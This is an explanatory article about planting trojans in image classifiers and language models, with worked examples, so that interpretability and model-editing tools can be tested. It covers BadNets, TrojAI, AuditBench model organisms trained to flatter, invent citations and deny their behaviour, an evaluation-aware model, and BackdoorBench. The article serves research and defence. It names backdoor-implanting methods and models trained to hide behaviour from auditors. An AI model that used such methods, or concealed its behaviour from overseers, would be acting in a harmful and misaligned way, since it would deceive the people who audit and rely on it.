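# Implanting and removing trojans to test interpretability and model-editing methods

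## Why implant a trojan to test an interpretability tool

A neural network is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts until the network gives mostly correct answers on a collection of examples. People don't write the rules that the trained network follows and can't simply read them off the weights. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to recover these rules. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 300 works, defines an interpretability method as any process that explains an AI system's computations in terms people can understand. Some tools mark the parts of a photograph that most influenced a classifier's answer. Others describe what a single neuron (one of the network's small computing units) responds to, or look for information in the activations, the numbers a network computes internally while it processes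 an input.

Model editing, the practical companion to this work, means changing chosen weights or components directly in the hope of altering one behaviour and leaving the rest alone. For example, researchers have looked for where a language model stores a particular fact and then rewritten the fact there. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, argues that better interpretability would help developers set bounds on the errors a system can make. He also argues that opacity rules out some uses of AI, such as mortgage assessments where the law requires an explanation.

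All of this depends on the explanations being right, which is hard to check. Suppose a researcher generates a picture that strongly excites one neuron in an image classifier, and the picture looks like a dog. The researcher hypothesises that the neuron detects dogs. A weak test is to check whether the neuron responds more to photographs of dogs than to other photographs, but a neuron can respond to dogs without the network using it to recognise them. A stronger test is ablation, which means removing or neutralising a component to see what the network does without it. If the network gets worse at recognising dogs, the neuron plays some causal part. Even then, the neuron may do other things that nobody thought to look for, and the result holds only for the kind of pictures the researcher tried. Räuker and colleagues complain that the field often stops after forming the hypothesis and treats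 it as a conclusion.

There are ways to weed out bad explanations without knowing the right one. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) says that, at a minimum, a check must be able to refute an explanation as well as support it. A method that returns the same explanation after someone has randomised the network's weights cannot be explaining that network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends making this a routine statistical test, with a randomised copy of the network as the comparison. For probing, which trains a small classifier to read information out of the activations, the test eliminated some false discoveries and made the reported effects much smaller. But passing it shows only that a finding is probably not an artefact of the method. The finding could still be wrong or far from complete. In May 2026, *High-Dimensional Statistics*,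 a review of that field, reported that there was still no consensus on how to assess whether an interpretation is complete or will generalise.

Model editing has the same problem. If an engineer disables a component and an unwanted behaviour disappears from the test prompts, the edit may have removed the mechanism behind the behaviour or only suppressed it on those prompts. The edit may also have damaged something that nobody tested. An engineer who never knew what the network was computing has little to compare the result with.

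One way out is to put something into the network on purpose.

### A worked example

A trojan, also called a backdoor, is a hidden behaviour that someone deliberately puts into a network and that a particular input feature switches on. For example, a tester might have 50,000 labelled photographs for training a classifier to recognise ten kinds of animal. She pastes a small blue triangle into the corner of 500 of them, changes their labels to "horse" whatever animal they show, and trains the network on the whole collection. This method of implanting a trojan, by altering a small part of the training data, is called data poisoning. The network learns the ten animals from the 49,500 untouched photographs, and from the other 500 it learns that a blue triangle means "horse". The triangle is the trigger, and the payload is what the network does when the trigger is present, which here is to answer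 "horse".

Two numbers describe the result. Clean accuracy is the share of test inputs without the trigger that the network handles correctly. The network correctly labels 9,400 of 10,000 new photographs without triangles, so its clean accuracy is 94%. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test inputs with the trigger on which the payload appears. The tester pastes the triangle into 1,000 new photographs of animals other than horses, because the network should label a real horse "horse" even without a trojan. The network labels 970 of these photographs "horse", so the ASR is 97%.

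She also trains a control, a comparable network that never had the trojan. It classifies 95% of the ordinary photographs correctly and mistakes 10 of the 1,000 triangle photographs for horses, which is the normal error rate.

Now imagine a buyer who receives the trojaned network, knows nothing of the triangle, and runs an ordinary test. If *p* is the share of the buyer's test photographs that contain the trigger, then

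$$\text{measured accuracy} = (1-p)\times\text{accuracy without trigger} + p\times\text{accuracy with trigger}$$

With no triangles in the test set, *p* is zero and the second term vanishes, so the buyer measures 94% whether the trojan works every time or never. If three of the 10,000 photographs had a blue triangle in the corner, the trojan would cause at most three more errors, lowering accuracy by 0.03 of a percentage point. Collecting ten times as many photographs of the same kind would not help, since *p* would stay the same. The buyer also can't measure the one-point gap to the clean control, because they don't have that control.

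*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) defines the attack so that a trojaned network still passes ordinary accuracy tests. In its scenario, a customer hires an outside company to train a network and accepts the result if it reaches a target accuracy on examples the company has never seen. A malicious company therefore has to meet that target while also making the network misbehave whenever the trigger appears. In the paper's street-sign experiment, one trigger was a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign, which made the network report a speed limit. Accuracy on clean images fell by less than 1%. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), from a US intelligence research programme, still describes trojans as dormant during normal testing.

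That is dangerous for a security team but useful for someone testing an interpretability tool, because the tester has ground truth about one fault, which she implanted herself. She can give the network to a colleague who has the tool but doesn't know about the blue triangle. The tool has helped if the colleague finds the triangle. If he finds a red circle instead, the explanation is wrong, however convincing the pictures look. The test also makes it possible to interpret an empty result. When a tool finds nothing in an ordinary network, nobody can tell whether the network has no fault or the tool is poor. Here the fault is certainly present, so finding nothing means the tool missed it.

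A trojan gives an editing method an equally definite target. Successful removal should lower the attack success rate from 97% to near the control's 1%, while clean accuracy stays around 94%. The known answer covers only the planted behaviour, so it doesn't establish whether accidental flaws are as easy to find.

### From an auditing game to a benchmark

The idea started as a game between colleagues. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) describes how Olah's interpretability team at OpenAI used the game to judge its progress. One researcher modified a network, perhaps so that it classified any image containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another researcher received only the modified network and had to work out exactly what had changed, using interpretability tools and without looking at the network's errors. The team wanted tools that would catch problems reliably, because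 existing tools caught them only by luck.

In *Automating Auditing*, Hubinger (2021) turned the game into a research proposal for language models, with three players. A judge specifies how the model should behave, such as completing text the way an average person on the internet would. An attacker produces a model that violates the specification, usually by fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model on a smaller dataset) or by changing weights by hand, and aims for the worst violation that the auditor is likely to miss. The auditor can examine the model's internals, but not its training data or the original model, and must describe what is wrong. The judge, who knows what the attacker did, scores the description. In one of Hubinger's examples, the attacker fine-tunes a model on media from only one side of politics. The auditor notices that the model brings up politics too often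 but misses the slant, and gets a medium-low score.

Hubinger chose to let the auditor run the model on any input the auditor can produce. If the auditor could examine only the model's internals, the rules would force the auditor to use interpretability tools. Since the auditor can also run the model, those tools have to outperform ordinary testing, and the attacker has to plant something that ordinary testing won't find.

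Having an adversary choose the flaw also makes the score measure something closer to an understanding of the whole model, because the auditor has to find a part that someone else picked. Researchers who explore a network freely can report whichever parts turned out to be understandable, which Hubinger calls best-case transparency. Hubinger's larger ambition was to train a language model to do the auditing, and planted flaws would help with that too, since each one comes with a correct description to train on.

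Another example shows that testers can be wrong about the ground truth. The attacker removes every mention of transformer-based language models, the family that includes most modern chatbots, from the training data. The auditor finds that the resulting model can still explain BERT, a well-known member of the family, and lacks only the word "transformer". The judge gives the auditor a high score even though this finding contradicts what the attacker meant to do, because the attacker had done the job badly. Testers know for certain what they did to the training data or the weights, but they have to measure how it affected the network. For a trojan, the ASR measures this effect, which is one reason trojans suit these tests better than vaguer modifications.

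Räuker and colleagues brought the idea into the research literature the following year. They wanted standard benchmarks for interpretability, and said it was tractable to judge tools by how well they help a person find flaws that an adversary has implanted. They argued that this would measure practical usefulness far more directly than the ad hoc evaluations then in use.

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, then built such a benchmark by implanting 12 trojans in an image classifier. Human volunteers used the tools to try to name the triggers, and no single tool led them to the right answer more than half the time on average. Casper and colleagues deliberately chose triggers that people can see and recognise, because they were evaluating tools meant for human overseers, whereas security researchers worry most about triggers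 too faint for people to notice. They cautioned that their benchmark is not a sufficient measure of a tool's value, and suggested that trojan implantation, trojan removal and reverse-engineering could each be the basis of another benchmark.

### Three tests of understanding

Those suggestions follow a scheme that Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT, set out in a 2023 series of posts called *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*. Casper thinks an interpretation should be judged by whether someone can do something useful with it, and lists three possible uses: predicting how a system will handle new inputs, controlling the system by editing it, and replacing it with a simpler system that does the same job. Each use can be tested on a problem whose answer the tester already knows.

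Prediction corresponds to finding a trojan. Someone who understands the animal classifier can predict, before anyone has shown it a triangle, that it will label a cow as a horse if the photograph contains a blue triangle. Many tools can't help with this. Feature attribution methods mark the parts of a given input that influenced the output, so they can point to the triangle only if the user already has a photograph with a triangle in it. Feature synthesis methods construct new inputs that strongly produce a chosen output, so they might produce something blue and triangular even if the user has no such photograph. Casper and colleagues consider it realistic to assume that the user has none, because the failures that matter in practice are often missing from every available dataset.

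The corresponding test of control is to insert or remove a trojan, and Casper adds that the edit should be clean. Anyone with access to the training data can implant a trojan by poisoning that data, without understanding the network. But editing chosen weights directly so that the network labels images with a green square "goat", and changing nothing else, requires some correct understanding of what those weights do.

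Removing a trojan does not by itself show that an interpretability tool works. An engineer might retrain the whole network on clean photographs and remove the trojan without ever learning where it was. In a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, Casper described discovering trojans as an interpretability problem and removing them as a robustness problem. Removal becomes a test of understanding when the tool first identifies the components that carry the trojan (localisation) and the engineer then edits only those. That may be why Casper called BackdoorBench, an existing benchmark of trojan attacks and defences, only "somewhat related" to what he had in mind. Barez (2026) writes in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* that current methods "rarely connect understanding to action".

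Replacement is the most demanding test. A trojan is a single planted association, and finding it doesn't explain the rest of the network. To test whether a tool can account for everything a network does, the tester needs a network whose entire task is known. She might train one on labels generated by a short rule, such as "answer yes if the larger of the two numbers is even", and ask the tool's user to write down the rule. Or she might construct the weights directly from a program. The constructed network provides a more reliable answer key, because a trained network may have learned some other procedure that agrees with the rule on the training examples. A user who correctly described that procedure would then be marked wrong.

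## How trojans and other known properties are implanted

Most testers implant a property through the training data. They train the network on examples of the behaviour they want, together with ordinary examples, and then measure what it has learned. Testers can also change the weights directly. They often end up knowing less about the network than they intended, and how much they know depends on the method they used.

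### Image classifiers

Data poisoning, the method used to implant the blue-triangle trojan in the animal classifier, does not fully determine what the network learns, because more than one rule can fit the same labels. If the tester had pasted triangles only onto cows and labeled those images as horses, the network might have learned that a cow with a triangle is a horse, or that anything with a triangle is a horse.

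Reese and colleagues built trojaned classifiers for TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme. In the early rounds, they put pictures of traffic signs on street backgrounds and added a coloured polygon as the trigger. They often wanted the polygon to make the network mistake one type of sign for another without affecting how it classified the rest. During training, they therefore also pasted the polygon onto other signs and kept the correct labels, so the network could not fit the data by treating the polygon itself as a sign. Other triggers worked only in a certain position or colour, and a single network could contain up to four triggers.

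After this kind of training, the tester knows the trigger, the payload and the classes the trigger is meant to affect, but she still has to check that the network learned the trojan. The programme's datasets contain 19,264 networks, about half of them trojaned. The team left out a further 28,235, either because they missed the accuracy criteria or because it had made more than it needed.

Researchers can implant a trojan or other known property by training a new network or fine-tuning an existing one. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little, and the original network can serve as the clean control. Reese and colleagues trained from scratch where they could, because networks that start from different random weights end up with weights that are far apart, which makes the test harder and more varied.

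A polygon on a traffic sign looks deliberately added. Real objects make more natural triggers, but the tester needs pictures of the same object alongside many different classes. For *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020), the researchers found no suitable public dataset for face recognition, so they took 3,205 photographs of 10 volunteers, 2,670 of them with one of seven everyday objects in view. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) describes a method that takes less work. Large public collections such as ImageNet and Open Images already contain many photographs of two or more objects, so the researchers wrote software that searches them for possible triggers and the classes those triggers could affect. The tester then changes only the labels. Casper and colleagues made some of their 12 image trojans this way.

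The drawback is that she knows the trigger less exactly. Suppose she relabels every photograph that contains a fork. Most of those will also contain a plate and a table, and the network may have learned to respond to either. She would need to test the network on photographs of plates without forks before marking an answer wrong.

### Language models

To plant a trojan in a language model, the tester adds a trigger phrase to some of the training prompts and writes the payload into the answers to those prompts. Fine-tuning on this text then makes the model more likely to produce the payload when a prompt contains the phrase.

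Fine-tuning a trojan into a model can teach the model more than the tester intended. One of the TrojAI trigger phrases was "mercury laboratory thermometer". The model learned the payload, but it also saw the phrase so often during fine-tuning that it would complete the phrase when given only "mercury". In a later set of models, the payload was to answer the user's question correctly and then drift into an advertisement for a fictional product. These models wrote new advertisements to suit new questions, going well beyond the examples in the training data. The tester therefore knew what kind of output to expect but had no list of exact outputs, and had to judge whether each answer contained the payload.

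A model organism is a language model that researchers have trained to have a known unusual behaviour so that they can study it. Many implanted properties have no trigger phrase. The model organisms in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) include some that treat false facts as true, some that withhold a secret word, and one that developed a preference for cats after training on sequences of numbers.

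### A case in full: AuditBench

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 model organisms from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a chat model from Meta that anyone can download. They chose 14 behaviours, some of which, such as flattering the user, show up in almost any conversation. Others appear only in particular circumstances. One model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic but treats everyone else normally, and another invents citations when a user asks for sources on AI safety.

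The team implanted each behaviour in two ways. In one, Llama learned from example conversations. To make these, the team instructed a version of Anthropic's Claude to play PRISM-4, a fictional assistant with the chosen behaviour. A second Claude model invented 3,000 scenarios, including borderline ones in which the behaviour should not appear, and played the user in a short conversation for each. Another 3,000 conversations began with everyday opening messages from a public collection, so half of the training set showed PRISM-4 in ordinary conversations. The team then fine-tuned Llama on all 6,000, training it to predict only the assistant's words and not the user's.

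The other route used fictional documents instead of demonstrations. A Claude model wrote a fictional history, with about ten key facts, in which researchers discover the behaviour in PRISM-4. A smaller Claude model expanded this into 40,000 documents about evaluations of PRISM-4. Fine-tuning on the documents taught Llama to predict text *about* an assistant that behaves this way. When the team later began a conversation by telling the model it was PRISM-4, without mentioning the behaviour, the model behaved as the documents described.

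*Believe It or Not* (2025) tested which features of the training documents affect how firmly a model believes an implanted fact. The documents needed to agree with one another and state the central claims clearly, but realism mattered much less. Replacing fictional people and institutions with famous ones, or removing them altogether, made little difference, though replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the belief somewhat.

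On both routes, the team left Llama's original weights alone and trained a small addition to them, called an adapter. If *W* is one of the model's weight matrices, the modified model uses

$$W' = W + BA$$

where *B* has only 64 columns and *A* only 64 rows. For a square matrix with 8,192 rows, *W* contains about 67 million numbers, while *B* and *A* together contain about one million. Training changes only *B* and *A*. This is cheaper than adjusting all the weights, and it's convenient for a tester because deleting the adapter restores the untouched model exactly.

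At this stage, many of the models would describe their behaviour when asked. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, models trained on documents did so on about 51% of the prompts meant to draw it out, compared with about 9% for models trained on conversations. This difference fits the training data, since the documents describe the behaviour and the conversations only show it. The team then used two methods to train the models not to admit the behaviour, so that an auditor could not discover it just by asking. Combining fourteen behaviours, two ways of implanting them and two kinds of further training gives 56 models.

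Finally, the team checked that the models had acquired their behaviours. For each model, an automated pipeline generated 50 new scenarios meant to elicit the behaviour, and another language model scored the responses on a ten-point scale. The team measured the share of scenarios with a score of at least five. They ran the same test on the unmodified Llama, because an ordinary chat model may already flatter people or give way to them when they are wrong. All 56 models showed their behaviour more often than the unmodified Llama did.

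### Changing weights directly

A tester can also calculate new weights directly instead of training on examples. Reese and colleagues describe a family of methods that began with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which Meng and colleagues developed to rewrite single facts in a language model. ROME treats one part of a middle layer as a lookup table. A vector *k*, the key, represents the subject of the sentence, and the weights turn it into a vector *v*, the value, which represents what the model associates with that subject.

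The edit has three steps. The tester runs several texts that mention the subject through the model and records the activations at that point, which give her *k*. She then searches for a new value *v\** that makes the model produce the words she wants. Last, she solves an equation for a new weight matrix *W′* such that

$$W'k = v^{*}$$

while the outputs for other keys change as little as possible. To implant a trojan this way, she uses the trigger as the subject and the payload as the words. Li and colleagues did this in a method called BadEdit with just 15 ordinary examples and 15 poisoned counterparts. On models with 1.5 billion and 6 billion weights, the attack success rate was often close to 100%, with a negligible loss of ordinary performance. Grimes and colleagues later showed that the key can stand for a whole topic, such as computer science, instead of a particular phrase.

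The tester knows exactly which weights she changed, so she can check whether a localisation tool finds them. Poisoned data doesn't allow this check, because training spreads small changes over every weight it is allowed to adjust. Even with a direct edit, she has not established which earlier parts of the network produce *k* in response to the trigger, or how the later layers turn *v\** into words.

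### What makes an implant clean

In a clean implant, the behaviour appears when the trigger is present, appears no more often than before when the trigger is absent, and nothing else about the network has changed. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, give measures for each part. The target-behaviour rate is

$$r(M) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{trig}}}\big[\mathbf{1}\{M(x)\text{ shows the behaviour}\}\big]$$

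Here *x* is an input drawn from a set with the trigger, *M(x)* is the model's output, and the bracket equals 1 if the output shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. The symbol 𝔼 means the average, so *r* is the share of triggered inputs on which the behaviour appears. For a trojan, *r* is the attack success rate. The second measure, *r*<sub>c</sub>, is the same average over matched inputs, from which the tester has removed only the trigger, as far as possible.

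An invented example shows why a tester needs both. She wants a chat model to end its reply with a proverb whenever the user mentions a lighthouse, so she fine-tunes it on 1,000 conversations that show this behavior. She then tries 200 new requests that mention lighthouses. The fine-tuned model ends 192 of its replies with a proverb, compared with two for the original model. With *r* at 96%, the implant looks successful.

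She replaces "lighthouse" with "windmill" in the same 200 requests, and 188 replies still end with a proverb, so *r*<sub>c</sub> is 94%. The model has learned to end every reply with a proverb, because every conversation in her training data ended with one. The trigger in her answer key does not exist. A colleague who reported that the model always adds proverbs would be right, but she would mark him wrong for not mentioning lighthouses. She can repair the implant by adding training conversations that contain neither lighthouses nor proverbs, which is why Sheshadri and colleagues included 3,000 ordinary conversations. If *r* is then 95% and *r*<sub>c</sub> is 2%, she has a trigger, although she should also test "harbour" and "sailor" before concluding that the trigger is the word "lighthouse" rather than the seaside in general.

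*r*<sub>c</sub> should be compared with the untouched model's rate, which may be well above zero. Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to show three biases when answering multiple-choice medical questions: choosing aggressive treatment if the patient is young, choosing a low dose if the patient is Asian, and diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis if the patient is a woman. Aggressive treatment is sometimes correct, so even the untouched model chose it for 22.8% of the matched patients who were not young. The team set thresholds with these rates in mind and tested hundreds of candidate models trained with different settings and random seeds.

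| Bias | Untouched model: *r* / *r*<sub>c</sub> | Required *r* | Permitted *r*<sub>c</sub> | Candidates that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 29.6% / 22.8% | at least 60% | at most 30% | 43 of 279 |
| Race | 25.6% / 24.4% | at least 60% | at most 30% | 61 of 162 |
| Gender | 4.4% / 2.4% | at least 75% | at most 5% | 59 of 162 |

Only 163 of the 603 candidates passed. Some of the failures were milder versions of the proverb case. One group of 12 models with the age bias had an average *r* of 62.7%, above the threshold, but their average *r*<sub>c</sub> was 33.7%, and only two met both requirements. The pass/fail results are also imprecise because each test set had only 50 questions. A model whose true rate is 60% could easily score about 53% or 67%.

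The check in AuditBench measures only *r*, because the behaviour should appear in every scenario it uses. That is enough for a model that is supposed to flatter everybody, but it doesn't measure how the model that is supposed to favour Anthropic researchers treats other people.

"Everything else" is the hardest part to measure, because no list of things to check could be complete. Wang and colleagues compare the model with its unmodified original on a general knowledge exam and on the quality of its ordinary conversation. They also check whether its reasoning and activations still look natural. All 11 earlier projects they reviewed reported the target-behaviour rate, but only four clearly reported general knowledge, and none fully measured ordinary conversation.

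Sheshadri and colleagues found an unintended behaviour when they searched 11,060 transcripts of their first set of models for behaviours they had not planted. In about a fifth of the transcripts, the model finished its answer and then wrote the user's next message. Almost all of these transcripts came from models given one of the two kinds of further training. A bug in the data for that method caused the problem. In an average of 11.2% of the training pairs, the text the model was trained to imitate was a user's message. The team corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated its experiments. In the worst-affected model, the rate on a targeted test fell from 66.3% of responses to 0.6%, and the team judged the remaining cases to be false alarms. Three of the retrained models kept 95.4% of the original's performance on tests of following instructions, but they sometimes wandered off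 topic or made up facts, such as the number of weights in PRISM-4. An auditor who reported the invented user messages in the first set would have found a real flaw that was not on the answer key.

### Knowing the behaviour without knowing the mechanism

When the trigger for an implanted behaviour is a belief, testers can't paste it into a prompt, and even a careful tester may not know exactly what sets the behaviour off. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) set out to train a model to print the section sign (§) in its answer whenever it believes that someone is evaluating it. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, on 164,470 documents about a fictional family of models with this habit, and then trained it further to avoid mentioning evaluation in its written reasoning.

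The sign appeared in 99.7% of answers on a standard multiple-choice knowledge exam, without any hint that this was a test. On a well-known set of harmful requests, which is also an evaluation, it appeared in only 5.0% of answers, but this rose to 94.3% when the instructions stated that the conversation was an evaluation. The model evidently associates the sign with evaluation, but without such a statement it mostly produces the sign on evaluations that look like exam questions. In one test where the model acts as an agent, the rate stayed below 1% even with that statement.

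The larger gap is that a tester who has measured *r* and *r*<sub>c</sub> can predict what the network will do when the trigger appears, but usually can't say which components produce the behaviour. Reese and colleagues looked for these components in a question-answering model with a very simple trojan, which made the model answer "playfully" whenever that word occurred anywhere in the text. They used sparse autoencoders, small additional networks that break activations down into thousands of separate features, in the hope that each feature corresponds to one recognisable idea. They trained one autoencoder for each of the model's 12 layers, with 16,384 features apiece, and did the same for a clean model of the same design.

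Next they ran Wikipedia passages through both models. Some contained "playfully", some the harmless control word "talkative", and some neither. The team recorded which features were active on neutral words such as years and city names. If one of the features represented the trojan, "playfully" should have changed the set of active features more in the trojaned model than in the clean one, and "talkative" should not have. In several layers the sets did differ more in the trojaned model, but the same thing happened when the team compared harmless passages with each other. They could not conclude that any feature represented the trojan, even though they knew the trigger, the payload and the model's design. Such a feature may exist, and the autoencoders may have missed it.

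Reese and colleagues had more success with a simpler method on other models. They took 40 language models with fixed trigger phrases and trained a probe at each layer to predict from the activations whether the trojan was about to produce its payload. On average, the best probe for each trojan ranked a triggered input above an untriggered one about 93% of the time, and for nearly all the trojans performance levelled off after the fourth layer. They infer that most of the trojan behaviour has appeared by then. But a probe only shows that information is present at a layer, and many components contribute to each layer, so the result narrows the search without identifying which components produce the behaviour.

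This limits what an implanted trojan can be used to test. If a tool's user names a trigger, the tester can compare it with the one she planted. She usually has no list of the neurons that implement the trojan, unless she edited the weights herself or built the network from a program. To test a set of neurons the user names, she can disable them and measure *r*, *r*<sub>c</sub> and ordinary performance again.

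## BackdoorBench and its measures of implantation and removal

Most research on trojans comes from computer security, where researchers design methods to implant them (attacks) and to detect or remove them (defences). BackdoorBench is the standard benchmark for both. It provides trojaned networks with documented triggers, and measures of how well a removal has worked.

Wu, Chen and colleagues published the first edition of *BackdoorBench* in 2022 because they could not tell from the existing papers how well the methods worked. Attacks and defences were overtaking each other quickly, but each paper compared its method with only a few earlier ones, on a few networks and datasets, and under its own assumptions about what the attacker controls. Many methods were also hard to reproduce. A defence that lowers the attack success rate to 2% in one paper isn't necessarily better than one that lowers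 it to 10% in another, because the second may have been tested against a stronger attack or on a network that is harder to repair.

### From poisoned data to a score

BackdoorBench is software that runs attacks and defences under the same conditions. Its simplest attack is BadNets, named after the 2017 paper. To run it, the software might start with CIFAR-10, a public dataset with 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. At a poisoning ratio of 5%, it takes 2,500 of them, puts a white 3-by-3-pixel square in the bottom right corner of each, and changes their labels to "aeroplane". It then trains a network on the whole dataset and passes the trojaned network to a defence, often with a small set of clean photographs. The defence returns a repaired network. The software measures both networks on test photographs with and without the square, and the user can run analysis tools on the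 networks' activations.

In some of the other attacks, the attacker controls the training as well as the data. In WaNet, for example, the trigger is a slight warping of the whole image, and the attacker trains the network so that other warpings do not activate the backdoor.

The first edition of BackdoorBench had eight attacks and nine defences. Wu and colleagues ran every attack against every defence, and also without a defence, at five poisoning ratios from 0.1% to 10%, on five network designs and four datasets. This took 8,000 runs, 800 of them without a defence. In January 2024, they described a second edition with 16 attacks and 27 defences, and by July it had 20 attacks and 32 defences. They tested 12 of the attacks against 16 of the defences, on four networks and four datasets, in 11,492 evaluations. Testing every combination would have taken 15,360, but some were impossible because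 an attack that may alter only images of one class can run out of images at a high poisoning ratio.

The team kept each method's settings fixed across runs. According to the supplement to the first edition, they used the settings that a method's inventors recommended, or else looked for settings that reproduced the published results. They argue that a defender in practice has no rule for finding the best settings, so sensitivity to settings should count against a method. This is reasonable, but it means that a bad result on one network may come from unsuitable settings.

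### What the defences do

The 32 defences in the second edition act at four different points:

| When it acts | What it mostly does | Defences |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Finds poisoned images in the training data so that the defender can discard them | 5 |
| During training | Changes the training procedure so that the network doesn't retain the trojan | 3 |
| After training | Repairs a trojaned network | 18 |
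| While the network is in use | Checks each incoming image for signs of a trigger | 6 |

Repairs after training are the closest to model editing, though some work without any idea of where the trojan is. Plain fine-tuning continues training on clean images in the hope that the network loses the trojan. Fine-pruning removes neurons that stay inactive on clean images, on the theory that the trojan relies on them, and then fine-tunes what is left. Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) changes neurons' weights in the most harmful direction it can find and removes the neurons most sensitive to the change. Neural Cleanse searches for a small change that would push images of any class into one particular class. If it finds one, it treats it as the trigger and uses it to repair the network.

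Networks usually learn a trojan faster than they learn the ordinary classes. Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL), a method that acts during training, therefore sets aside the 1% of training images that the network learns fastest and later trains the network to get them wrong.

Fine-pruning and ANP both involve localisation, since both require choosing which neurons to remove, but BackdoorBench scores only the repaired network, not this choice.

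### Robust accuracy

Clean accuracy and the attack success rate leave out something important, which is what happens to the triggered images that no longer go to the attacker's class. BackdoorBench therefore also measures robust accuracy, the share of triggered inputs that the network gives their correct label. The test leaves out images that belong to the attacker's class anyway, so every triggered image falls into exactly one of three groups:

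$$\text{ASR} + \text{robust accuracy} + \text{share with some other wrong label} = 1$$

Suppose a tester has 1,000 triggered images. Before the defence, the network puts 980 of them in the attacker's class, labels 15 correctly and gets five wrong in some other way. Afterwards, those counts are 30, 620 and 350. Robust accuracy is only 62%, even though the ASR has fallen from 98% to 3%, so the ASR alone would overstate the defence's success. If a clean control labels 930 of the same images correctly, the repaired network gets 310 more wrong than the control does. The trigger now rarely produces the attacker's chosen answer, but it may still be disrupting the network, which might be enough for an attacker who only wants a car to miss a stop sign.

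The benchmark's "label-consistent" attack provides a more extreme case. The attacker puts the trigger only on images that really are aeroplanes, keeps their labels, and distorts the images slightly so that their activations in a clean network resemble those of triggered images from another class. According to the supplement, at a poisoning ratio of 10%, fine-pruning lowered the ASR of this attack from 99.92% to 0.44% and raised clean accuracy from 84.59% to 89.53%. By those two measures the repair was excellent, but robust accuracy was only 13.32%, so the network gave about 86% of the triggered images a wrong label other than "aeroplane".

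Robust accuracy needs a baseline too, because a trigger can make an image harder to recognise even for a network without a trojan. At poisoning ratios from 0.5% to 10%, no defence against the label-consistent attack raised robust accuracy above 65% on the same network design, PreAct-ResNet18. The fair baseline for 13.32% is therefore probably a little over 60%, rather than the roughly 90% that the network achieves on clean images.

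The second edition adds two measures that combine these numbers. The defence effectiveness rate (DER) is

$$\text{DER} = \frac{\max(0,\ \text{fall in ASR}) - \max(0,\ \text{fall in clean accuracy}) + 1}{2}$$

and the robust improvement rate (RIR) replaces the fall in ASR with the rise in robust accuracy:

$$\text{RIR} = \frac{\max(0,\ \text{rise in robust accuracy}) - \max(0,\ \text{fall in clean accuracy}) + 1}{2}$$

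The DER and RIR both range from 0 to 1, and a defence that changes nothing scores 0.5 on each. If clean accuracy in the invented case falls from 94% to 92%, the DER is (0.95 − 0.02 + 1) / 2 = 0.965, and the RIR is (0.605 − 0.02 + 1) / 2 = 0.79. Fine-pruning against the label-consistent attack has a DER of 0.997 but an RIR of only 0.57.

Including clean accuracy also exposes defences that destroy the network. On a vision transformer, ABL lowered the ASR of BadNets from 94.11% to zero, but clean accuracy fell to exactly 10%, the score a network gets by giving every image the same label when there are ten equally common classes. The ASR was zero because that label was not "aeroplane", the attack's target. The DER was 0.55, barely better than the score for doing nothing.

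### What the comparisons found

**Poisoning ratio.** Without a defence, more poisoned images generally make a trojan more reliable. On CIFAR-10 and PreAct-ResNet18, the ASR of BadNets was 1.23% at a poisoning ratio of 0.1% (50 images), 50.06% at 0.5% and 95.03% at 10%. But heavier poisoning can make a trojan easier to remove. After fine-tuning, the ASR of the label-consistent attack was 87.16% at a ratio of 1%, 96.34% at 5% and 11.34% at 10%. Heavier poisoning also helped ABL. None of the 500 images it set aside were poisoned at a ratio of 5%, whereas all of them were at 10%.

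Wu and colleagues suggest that heavy poisoning makes the network fit clean images less well, so that fine-tuning on clean images changes it more. For this attack there may be a simpler reason. A poisoning ratio of 10% means poisoning 5,000 images, which is every aeroplane in the CIFAR-10 training set, so no ordinary aeroplanes are left to train on. That would explain why clean accuracy was only 84.59%, against 93.29% at a ratio of 5%. Fine-tuning then introduces ordinary aeroplanes for the first time. This can't be the whole explanation, since the ASR of Input-aware, an attack that isn't limited to one class, also fell much further after fine-tuning at 10% than at 5%.

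**Network design.** The same attack can succeed on one network and fail on another. At a poisoning ratio of 10%, BadNets had an ASR of 95.93% on VGG-19 and 9.51% on EfficientNet-B3. But EfficientNet-B3 reached only 64.69% accuracy on CIFAR-10 even without poisoning, because the team trained every network from scratch with a basic procedure. Its low ASR may therefore reflect the training more than any resistance to trojans. Similarly, fine-tuning lowered the vision transformer's clean accuracy from 94.58% to 42.00%, possibly because the team kept the settings they used for the other networks.

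After a defence, the share of triggered images given a wrong label other than the attacker's target grew with the number of classes, from CIFAR-10, which has ten, through datasets with 43, 100 and 200. Wu and colleagues conclude that recovering the correct label is harder when there are more labels to choose from. Part of the increase comes from errors that clean networks also make. A clean PreAct-ResNet18 labels only 57.81% of images correctly on Tiny ImageNet, the 200-class dataset, so even a perfect repair would leave many errors. This doesn't explain why the share was larger on the 43-class traffic-sign dataset than on CIFAR-10, because clean networks are more accurate on the traffic signs.

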